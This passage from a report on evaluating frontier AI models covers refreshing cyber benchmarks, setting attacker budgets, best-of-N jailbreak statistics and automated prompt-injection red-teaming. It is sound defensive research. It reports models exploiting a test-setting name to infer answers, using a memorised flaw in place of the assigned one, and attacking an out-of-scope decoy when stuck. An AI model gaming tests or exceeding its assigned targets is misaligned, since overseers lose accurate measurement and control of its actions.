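Safeguard tests have a similar problem. If a protected model refuses every request in an old set, testers know it resists those requests, but not how much stronger an attack would need to be to succeed. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* found that models already handled most items safely in two of its six benchmarks.

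How a model solves an easy item may be more informative than whether it succeeds. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges compared transcripts of different models correctly solving the same kinds of items. Researchers used the comparisons to predict how well the models would do on harder items, and their error was less than a fifth of the error from saturated scores alone. But when they repeated the exercise with older models, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. An evaluator who used those judges to set an upper limit would have set it too low just when models had started improving in a new way.

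## Renewing difficulty at low cost

Building a new test can take months, as Zero Energy did. A team with less money needs ways to make an old test hard again, or at least to learn more from it.

### Refreshing items from new events

Software companies regularly publish fixes for newly found flaws. Each flaw is a possible test item that can't have been in existing models' training data. OpenAI used such flaws to update ExploitBench in summer 2026.

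*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) originally used 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a short description of a flaw and the code that repaired it, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Adding another V8 flaw takes little labour because a script does most of the building. Given the flaw's public identifier, the script finds the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code and writes the instructions for assembling the test environment. Flaws in a different program would need new grading software, because Lee and Brumley wrote theirs for V8.

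OpenAI reports on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on an internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5% on the same two tests. OpenAI built the new version because it suspected that Astra had learned about the old flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

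Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because OpenAI scored the two versions differently. The old version gave full marks for a flaw if the model ran its own code in any of five attempts, and partial marks for lesser progress. The new version counts only attempts in which the model ran its own code. The new score is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw, at least one of five attempts would succeed on about 92% of them. If it always succeeded on the same eight flaws and never on the others, five attempts would give 40%. The figure to compare with 100% therefore lies somewhere between 40% and 92%.

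The new tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to their age. They involve official Chrome releases as well as V8, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow a complete attack. Sol's 5.5% score was partly due to a limit of 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one action. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

Running a refreshed test can cost more than building it. In Lee and Brumley's experiments, the average attempt cost $51 with GPT-5.5 and $204 with Claude Mythos Preview. At those prices, five attempts at each of 20 flaws would cost about $5,100 with GPT-5.5 and $20,400 with Mythos Preview. A test may also create work afterwards, as when Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the refreshed test and OpenAI had to report them to the software's maintainers.

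Refreshed items soon become outdated, because a flaw published in June is new only to models whose training data ends before June. New items can also be scarce. Three months of V8 flaws gave OpenAI just 20. Scores on the new version also aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one. An evaluator can link the two by keeping a few old items in every new version, as long as those items still behave as they used to. Lee and Brumley made this easier by fixing the exact version of every software component in their environments.

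### Keeping items private and sharing them

Keeping test items secret delays leaks, and sharing them among developers spreads the cost of writing them. Irregular comes close to running a shared pool of secret items, since OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers all use its private tests, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company writes a scenario. Staff study a real attack, note the attacker's decisions and obstacles, and arrange them in a tree of possible routes. They then build a new network around that tree, with simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others. Irregular doesn't reuse published puzzles or release its scenarios.

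Unpublished laboratory results are a cheaper source of private test items, because somebody has already paid for the experiment. OpenAI obtained measurements of 411 small changes to a human protein from the company Velocity Bio. OpenAI showed Astra about half of the results and had it predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, so the test can still measure large improvements.

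Private tests also become too easy. When Irregular introduced its scenario tests, no model it had tried could solve any of them. Irregular later reported that Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. OpenAI has a test of 156 troubleshooting questions about laboratory procedures that weren't available online. Astra scored 48%, above the 36% needed to rank in the top fifth of experts, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test.

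The test environment can also reveal the answer to a private item. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target from groups of five, without being told how many did. Some early versions of Astra-era models worked out that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true".

Outsiders can't find a mistake like that in a private test. SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark, has a public grader, so OpenAI was able to examine it and found it insufficient. Irregular's clients have to trust the company, which benefits when developers believe that public tests are too easy.

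Sharing increases the risk of a leak. If six evaluators each had a 5% chance of leaking the items in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%. To test a developer's model, evaluators usually also have to send the items to the developer's computers. OpenAI offers to keep none of eligible customers' data, and evaluators could make that arrangement a condition of joining a pool.

Members of a pool could restore outside scrutiny by publishing each test item when they retire it, along with the grading software and the models' results. Outsiders would find faults late, but evaluators could still correct their conclusions.

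### Making variants of old tasks

An evaluator who can't afford new tasks can alter old ones. Changing the names, passwords and addresses in a task may catch a model that has memorised the solution, but it won't challenge a model that can solve the task without memorisation. To make the task harder, the evaluator has to remove a clue, block an easy route, add a step or, in a cyber range, add an AI defender.

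OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures so the model has to write its own answer. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered the new version, and the top fifth scored at least 54%. Astra scored 41%, or 45% if its refusals count as correct. The scientists' scores show that people can answer the new questions, so impossible questions don't fully explain Astra's errors. But without scores on both versions, nobody can tell how much harder the new format made the questions.

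An evaluator can cheaply measure whether a model does worse on variants of test items than on the originals by running it on both versions and counting the items on which the results differ. If six items change from pass to fail and none change the other way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. With four items, the figure is 12.5%, which is weak evidence. Running an older model, from before the original items became public, helps explain a difference. If only the newer model does worse on the variants, it has probably memorised the originals.

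A variant can also measure something new. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, and added a decoy system outside the task to see whether a model that couldn't solve the task would attack the decoy instead. Sol did so in about half of the runs (OpenAI first reported 56%, and its launch page lists 48%), while Astra never did. Tasks too hard to distinguish between models' skills can be useful for this kind of test, because a stuck model has an incentive to cheat.

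Software can generate unlimited test variants, but the grading may not be good enough to make them useful. In one OpenAI test, models designed DNA sequences from random starting points, and another AI program predicted how well each design would work. OpenAI retired the test because a higher score might only mean that the model had learned to copy the program's mistakes.

### Grading difficulty by tiers and hints

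Irregular sorts the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, its test on real software and hardware, into tiers by how hard it expects them to be. The range of difficulty keeps weak models from failing every challenge and strong models from passing them all.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels don't match the models' results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular's experts may have misjudged what is hard for an AI, or the challenges in a tier may vary too much. An evaluator should treat the tiers as predictions and re-sort the challenges once a few models have tried them. A model's first success in the Elite tier will be an early warning.

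Hints let one task serve at several levels of difficulty. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, published an open test with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. Every task comes at three levels:

| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
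| 1 | Also which pages have flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific known flaws and other hints |

GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding program Codex, was the strongest of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks without hints and 33.0% with more concrete hints. On the company networks, hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

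Comparing scores with and without hints shows where a model gets stuck. GPT-5.5's success rate on web tasks roughly doubled once it had hints about where to look, so finding the flaw was a large part of the problem. But it still failed two-thirds of the tasks with hints, so exploiting a known flaw was often too hard as well. If a model's score rose with hints but stayed low without them, an evaluator would have a warning that the model was close to managing the whole attack.

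Hints cost almost nothing to write, since each is a sentence or two stating something the test's author already knows. They stop helping once a model solves everything at level 0, because there are no hints left to remove. They also don't protect against leaks, and Liu and colleagues have put the whole test online.

Lee and Brumley give credit for partial progress, as AISI did on The Last Ones. They split each attack into 16 steps, which a program checks. In their main experiment, eight of the nine models never completed an attack, but Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws and Claude Haiku 4.5 only five. Mythos Preview completed 18 attacks. That was in May, and by September Astra had a perfect score, so the extra steps helped evaluators measure progress towards a perfect score but did not make one harder to reach.

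Help during an attempt has less predictable effects than a hint at the start. Lee and Brumley also tried prompting models that had stalled or were running out of turns. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 got past the triggering stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on eight instead of 16. Technical failures that ended Gemini's runs early became about three times as common, so the prompts may not explain all of its decline.

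### Learning more from tests that models have solved

When two models both solve a task, one may go straight to the answer while the other makes several false starts. The transcripts record this difference even though the scores are identical. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and elsewhere, measures how informative the difference is.

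The researchers recreated saturation using old results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they took the three strongest models from the previous half-year and treated the items that all three had solved as a saturated test. They used the harder items to calculate each new model's ability, which served as the true answer. They gave the prediction methods only transcripts of correct solutions to the easy items and the known abilities of seven or eight older models.

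The researchers tried four methods on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. They used a program to measure simple features such as length, converted each transcript into numbers that represent its meaning, had an AI judge score each transcript, and had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts. The baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones, since a model's perfect score on easy items gives no further information about its ability.

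| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| Simple features | 0.86 |
| Numerical representation of meaning | 1.01 |
| Judge scoring one transcript | 1.01 |
| Judge comparing two transcripts | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs cut the squared error 5.3-fold and was the only method that clearly beat the baseline overall. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat because it assumes that models haven't improved in half a year. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

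Pairwise judging worked best in coding and cybersecurity. In science and mathematics, its advantage over the baseline wasn't statistically significant. In cybersecurity, hiding either the model's reasoning or its tool use from the judge nearly quadrupled the error. That is a problem for outside evaluators, because developers often hide their models' reasoning. The method still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with their reasoning hidden, but that experiment covered only coding tasks.

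The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, in early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated all five by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. If the judge's estimate implied that a model would solve a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, an error of that size would put the real figure between 48% and 69%.

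An error like this matters more for safety than the method's good results in other periods. When models improve steadily, evaluators can make a reasonable guess from the trend, so they need transcripts less. They need them most when a model departs from the trend, which is when the judge was wrong. Because the judge underestimated the model, a developer who relied on it might have released the model with protections designed for a much weaker one, and the solved test would have produced no failures or surprises to reveal the mistake.

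The judge's error on the reasoning models may have come from how they worked rather than how much they had improved. The judge had learned to recognize ability from models that worked differently. In the later periods, its error didn't grow when new models were much stronger than the older ones. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error but left it far above the error for ordinary models.

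A judge used to longer explanations might misread a model like Astra. AISI found that Astra's written reasoning is more compressed than Sol's and that Astra can solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning down. In long cyber tests, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. Evaluators can therefore use transcripts to raise concerns about a model, but shouldn't use them to argue that it is too weak to be dangerous.

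The method is cheap because the transcripts already exist. Comparing one new model with eight older ones on 50 items takes 400 judgements.

### Choosing the most informative items for each model

An adaptive test skips items that are far too easy or too hard for a particular model. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that should be most informative at that level. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) followed a model through its training and found that the most informative items shifted from very easy to very hard as the model improved. Testing stops when the estimate is precise enough, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes.

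Suppose an evaluator has 60 items, ten at each whole-number difficulty from −2 to 3. All the items separate strong models from weak ones equally well (a discrimination of 2). The previous model had an ability of 0, so the program starts there but allows for a large change. The evaluator wants a standard error below 0.5.

| Item | Difficulty | Result | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
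| 1 | 0 | Pass | 1.0 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1 | Pass | 1.7 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 2 | Fail | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | Pass | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2 | Pass | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 2 | Pass | 2.3 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 2 | Fail | 2.0 | 0.45 |

The program stops after seven items, 88% fewer than the full 60. But about 15 items picked at random would have been just as precise, so careful selection cut the number needed by about half. The rest of the reduction came from accepting a less precise estimate, since running all 60 items would have lowered the standard error to 0.23.

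*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* measured how many fewer items an adaptive test needs on six safety benchmarks. The researchers estimated the items' properties from one group of models, then tested ten others and checked whether the adaptive test ranked them in the same order as the full benchmark. Wherever the adaptive test could reach a rank correlation above 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer items. The largest reduction was 99.9%, on AIR-Bench 2024, from 5,694 items to about six.

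Six items can rank models roughly correctly, but they can cover only a few of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories. A developer who wants to know whether a model ever helps with a particular harm still has to test for that harm.

Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that they take longer, because the choice of each item depends on the previous result, and that models take different tests, which makes them harder to compare. The delay is minor for short questions, but if every item took 15.4 hours, the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, seven in a row would take four and a half days. With a fixed set of informative items, the evaluator can avoid both problems by running all the items at once and giving every model the same ones. On the six safety benchmarks, fixed sets saved between 80% and 99.8%.

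*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with these methods, which usually need items whose properties are already known. The study of the safety benchmarks had results from 29 to 82 models for each benchmark, but a team that has just built a test may have results from only three.

Selecting items also can't make a test harder than its hardest items. If the next model in the worked example had an ability of 6, even the hardest items would be 3 units too easy, so the evaluator would need about 400 of them to reach the same precision.

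### An order for a small team

A small team should probably start by getting more from its existing test. It can remove hints, give credit for separate steps, and drop items that every recent model passes, keeping a few for comparison with earlier results. This takes days and needs no new items. It may also show that only part of the test has become too easy. On Irregular's narrower tasks, Astra averaged 100% at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% at evading detection, about the same as Sol. A team with these results could spend its money on the first two areas and leave the evasion tasks unchanged.

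Next, the team should add items based on recent events, because they address both leaked answers and outdated targets more directly than the other low-cost methods do. If a script can do most of the work of creating them, 10 or 20 new items before each major model release would be reasonable. The team should keep the items private until it replaces them, then publish them. If it can find trustworthy partners, sharing a pool of items would reduce the cost further, but negotiating the rules takes time, so the first refresh shouldn't wait for it.

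Variants of existing items are useful when recent events supply too few new ones. They are the second choice because each variant needs checking, and making one is wasted work if it turns out to be no harder than the original.

The team can start comparing transcripts once it has saved runs from several older models, so it should save complete transcripts from the start, even if nobody has time to read them yet. If the judge rates a new model far above its predecessors, the team should build harder items quickly, but a low rating shouldn't change its plans.

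Adaptive selection is the lowest priority because it saves the most on tests with hundreds of short items and results from dozens of models, which a small team with a few long cyber tasks doesn't have.

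## How much effort to give the attacker

Even a fresh, well-chosen test can make a model look weaker than it is if the simulated attacker has to give up early. The attacker's allowance is the number of attempts, the tokens per attempt, the tools in the scaffold and any preparation beforehand. These are all part of the threat model, but a team with little money tends to set them by what it can afford and then publish only a success rate.

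*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier hacking evaluations. Among those that allowed repeated attempts, the number per task ranged from three in Cybench to 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would have a 14% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts and a 79% chance in 30. As in the comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a bigger allowance could be mistaken for a real advantage.

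Scaffolds cause the same confusion. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested three scaffolds on five models, points out that published scores don't separate a model's ability from the effect of its scaffold.

### What repeated attempts add

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so:

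chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 299. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against someone who can try 100 times.

The attacker has to be able to start again, though. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer, from targets that remember what happened, such as a login page that locks after several wrong passwords. The attacker may get only one real attempt at the login page. The attacker also has to recognise a success. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in worked, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one is right.

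Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts by learning from their failures. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrote its own instructions after each failed attempt and solved more puzzles than it did with the same number of fresh attempts.

Averaging *p* over different goals can also overstate the effect of repeated attempts. Suppose a model always complies with one harmful request in 100 and never with the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at every request would still achieve only 1% of the goals, not the 63% expected if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success.

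*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by giving each harmful request its own success probability. It assumes these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. In one of its simulated settings (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 4), the average attempt succeeds 9% of the time. The simple formula would predict success on practically every request within 100 attempts. The beta distribution predicts success on about 74% of them, because many of the requests hardly ever work.

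Testers can use the same idea to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. They try each request *n* times, estimate *a* from the results, and calculate the share of requests that would still have failed after *N* attempts:

share failing after *N* = share failing after *n* × (*n* ÷ *N*)ᵃ

In the simulated setting, 26% of requests still fail after 100 attempts. After 1,000, the share would be 26% × 0.1^0.4, or about 10%. Feng and colleagues used this method on real jailbreaks and predicted success within 1,000 attempts from only 100 per request. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

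They also found that the better attack can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple changes to the characters in a request worked less often on the first attempt than a more elaborate method called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A team that could afford only one attempt per request would have mistaken ADV-LLM for the greater threat.

The method still assumes that repeated attempts at the same request are independent, so it doesn't account for the developer noticing and closing the account. It also needs some successes, because if every attempt at every request fails, the data can't show how quickly the success rate would rise with more attempts.

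### What a series of failures shows

Testers who see no successes can still calculate an upper limit on *p*. The usual 95% limit is the highest value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 failed runs, this gives 9.5%. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ *n*. Each run in the table is priced at $168, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range.

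| Failed runs, with no success | 95% upper limit on *p* | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | $1,680 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $5,040 |
| 59 | 5.0% | $9,912 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $50,232 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $503,160 |

The real cost would probably be higher, because a failed run continues until it reaches its token limit. At the median run's price per token, 299 failed runs of 100 million tokens each would cost about $69,000.

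Thirty failures can still leave a large risk. If *p* were 9.5%, an attacker who made another 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 30 attempts has no more than a 5% chance overall, testers would need to show that *p* is below 0.17%, which takes 1,753 failed runs and costs about $295,000. Meeting the same standard for other numbers of attempts also takes about 58 failed runs per attempt. Few evaluators can afford this for long attacks, but it's feasible for short jailbreak prompts that cost a fraction of a cent each.

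These limits also apply only to the configuration that failed. After 299 failures with a poor scaffold, *p* could still be high with a good one. The difference between what testers get out of a model and what someone else could is called the elicitation gap. Because of it, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls on developers to publish their test conditions, and to do elicitation work before releasing a model's weights, since they can't control the model afterwards.

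### How much the results change with effort

A low token limit can make a test greatly understate what a model can do, as AISI's results on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, show. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Across the seven models tested, the tenfold increase improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get the improvement. AISI later said that no model had completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a team that stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

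The same thing happens on shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs more than the last. But at the 50-million limit the average run cost only about $10 and none cost more than $60, so a low limit saves little money on tasks like these.

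A low token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Raising the limit to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend in time horizons about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

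Wei and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with a very small budget. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with downloadable weights, on 36 puzzles from a hacking contest for high school students. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, it solved 58%. They then gave the attacker eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of less than $36, and tried five ways to spend the time:

- making repeated attempts
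- allowing more rounds in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on 33 of its own successful solutions to other puzzles
- having the model redesign its scaffold

Of the five methods, rewriting the instructions worked best. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline, which would mean solving over 81% of the puzzles. None of the methods required outside help or a stronger model.

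Part of this improvement comes from the scoring. The baseline allowed one attempt, while the best result counted a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts worked. That's fair when the attacker can restart the puzzle, but the improvement was smaller when the attacker had only one chance. Preparation matters more then, because the attacker can train the model and improve the scaffold on a copy of the target before attacking the real one. The model and puzzles were also easy to improve on by today's standards, so the 40% figure probably won't apply to a frontier model on a hardened network.

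Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped. This is good advice where it's affordable, but AISI's scores on The Last Ones were still rising at 100 million tokens.

More tokens don't help on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), another AISI study, found that nearly doubling the budget on a software engineering test, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, added only 0.3 percentage points. Scores on a set of medical questions improved just as little when the limit rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. But on AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that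 performance eventually levelled off in every period it examined. These results are compatible if performance on hacking tasks levels off at a larger token budget, perhaps because a model can check whether an attack worked and try something else.

### Failures too rare to see in a test

Some failures are too rare to find in any reasonable number of test runs. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. On a service with 10 million daily conversations, it would happen about ten times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to appear once a model is in wide use.

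One way to predict such failures is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how Jones and colleagues applied it in 2025. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce the bad behaviour, then used those probabilities to forecast how the risk would grow with many more queries. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling the ones people will send, which is doubtful if an attacker is looking for unusual ones.

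Other methods try to find examples of the rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to produce them and found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline. The baseline samples until it has collected real examples, then trains on those, so it needs the most samples for the behaviours that are hardest to find. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that existing methods typically look for specific features in the output, keep the prompt fixed or need access to the model's internals.

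AISI says it is developing ways to forecast a model's performance at high budgets from lower-budget runs, but still lists this as an open question. An outside evaluator testing a 15-hour network attack therefore can't yet rely on such forecasts.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with 300 million tokens for The Last Ones could make 30 runs of 10 million or three of 100 million. The 30 short runs would probably produce no complete attack, since AISI never saw one below 30 million tokens. At the 30% success rate that AISI first measured for Claude Mythos Preview, the three long runs would have a 66% chance of producing at least one. It therefore makes sense to add more runs only once each is long enough to succeed.

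McFadyen and colleagues measured where that point lies on five tests outside cybersecurity by comparing one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Ten runs became better once the total reached about 219,000 tokens on expert knowledge questions, but only between 5 million and 10 million on tasks done at a computer's command line. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with ten runs on a mathematics test, although that test had only 12 problems.

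Very long runs eventually lose their advantage too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four AI agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving throughout, but at the largest budgets, extra tokens in the same run helped less than fresh attempts would have. A sensible procedure for a new test is to make two or three very long runs, see when progress slows, and set the limit for the remaining runs a little beyond that point.

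Testers can save more by stopping at the first success if the question is only whether a model can carry out an attack. With a true success rate of 20%, that would take about five runs on average and cost $840 at $168 per run, instead of $5,040 for a planned 30 runs. But so few runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

Testers can also stop a run before it finishes. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained two small programs on records of other agents doing the same tasks, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The run ends when either prediction is confident enough. On a set of 500 software engineering tasks that costs $715 to $935 to run once, this stopped about 35% of runs early and cut the number of steps by 26%. The predictions were 95% accurate, and each agent's measured success rate changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

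That accuracy is good enough for ranking coding agents but not for detecting a dangerous attack that succeeds 1% of the time, because a few wrong predictions could hide every success. Successes that come late in a run, like many of those AISI saw, are the most likely to be missed. A new cyber range also has no past runs to train the programs on. It would be safer to stop a run only when the model has reached its goal or is plainly stuck. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

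Money goes further if testers concentrate it where failure seems most likely. A team with 60 runs and ten possible attack routes could make two runs on each route, then use the other 40 on the two routes where the model got furthest. Partial progress is a useful guide because complete successes may be too rare to show up in two runs.

The team then has to be careful about what it reports, because the best of several results is often partly luck. If all ten routes had a true success rate of 10% and the team tried each one ten times, there would be a 52% chance that at least one route succeeded three or more times. *The Capability Frontier* corrects for this when it combines results from many models and runs. A small team can more simply choose a route from the first runs and calculate its success rate only from later ones. That rate describes the chosen route and shouldn't be used as the average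 over all the attacker's goals.

### Reporting success against cost

A single success rate also doesn't show how much each success costs the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have identical success rates on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 61% less. Similarly, Irregular found that successful runs on its tests of real software and hardware were much cheaper with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even at the same price per token.

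Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very low token limit, this figure is high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that would fail anyway.

Raising an attacker's token limit can increase both its success rate and the average number of tokens it uses per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On average, a success takes at most 40 million tokens at the lower limit and could take up to 167 million at the higher one. An attacker who can retry freely might prefer many short attempts, while one who expects to be caught after the first failure would choose a single long attempt.

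Testers can get the whole curve from one set of long runs by recording when each run succeeds. If 12 of 30 runs succeed, four of them before 20 million tokens, the success rate is 40% at the full limit and 13% at 20 million. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. A model told that it has plenty of tokens may use them less economically, so a few runs with a lower token limit are a useful check.

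### Today's attacker or next year's

The most realistic budget for a test is what the attacker can spend today. Giving a petty fraudster $50,000 of computing will exaggerate the present danger and may lead a developer to restrict a useful model unnecessarily. But a result has to remain valid until the next test, and the same attack may be much cheaper by then, as it was after the move from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

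Testers can calculate a margin if they are willing to guess how quickly costs will fall. If the cost of an attack halves every *h* months and the result has to last *T* months, then:

test budget = attacker's budget today × 2^(*T*/*h*)

If an attacker has $1,000 and the test result has to last a year, the test budget is $4,000 if costs halve every six months and $16,000 if they halve every three months. The budget therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate, and a single comparison between two OpenAI models is weak evidence for any particular rate.

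The size of the margin should depend on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can test again in three months and tighten the safeguards if necessary, so a small margin is enough. Once it has released the weights, anyone can keep using the model as computing gets cheaper and scaffolds improve, so the test should allow for several years of these changes. If the team can't afford such a test, it should state the budget it tested and not claim that the model is safe against attackers with more.

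A team that tests with a larger budget than today's attacker would spend also gets the result for today's attacker at almost no extra cost, because long runs show what happens at smaller budgets too. It can publish both results, for example "none of the 30 runs had succeeded after spending $1,000 each, and three had succeeded by $4,000". The developer could then release the model with its current protections and plan stronger ones before the cost of a successful attack falls from $4,000 to $1,000.

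## Automated red-teaming and what it leaves to people

Software can make hundreds of attempts at the same goal overnight, which few human testers could do. In each round of automated red-teaming, an attacking model proposes an input, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker uses the score to decide what to try next. The judge is usually another model, but a simple program is enough if a successful attack changes something the program can check, such as a bank record.

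*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds the same loop in most attacks that adapt to their target, including attacks by people. Automated systems differ in what they keep between rounds. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), some keep prompts, some an archive of varied attacks, and others strategies, notes or whole attack programs.

An evaluator can either show the attacking model the results so far or train it on them. Training takes far more computing power and usually means reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

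### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models improve by competing.

Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting an attack. Programs and AI judges check that the attack follows the rules, and an invalid one earns no reward. The defender then continues its task with the planted text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, while the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.

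Training the attacker took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so almost no outside evaluator could copy it. But letting an attacker test and revise its drafts takes little computing. In one of OpenAI's experiments, an attacker without this training succeeded more often when it revised one attack repeatedly than when it made the same number of separate attempts. Wei and colleagues found much the same with hacking puzzles.

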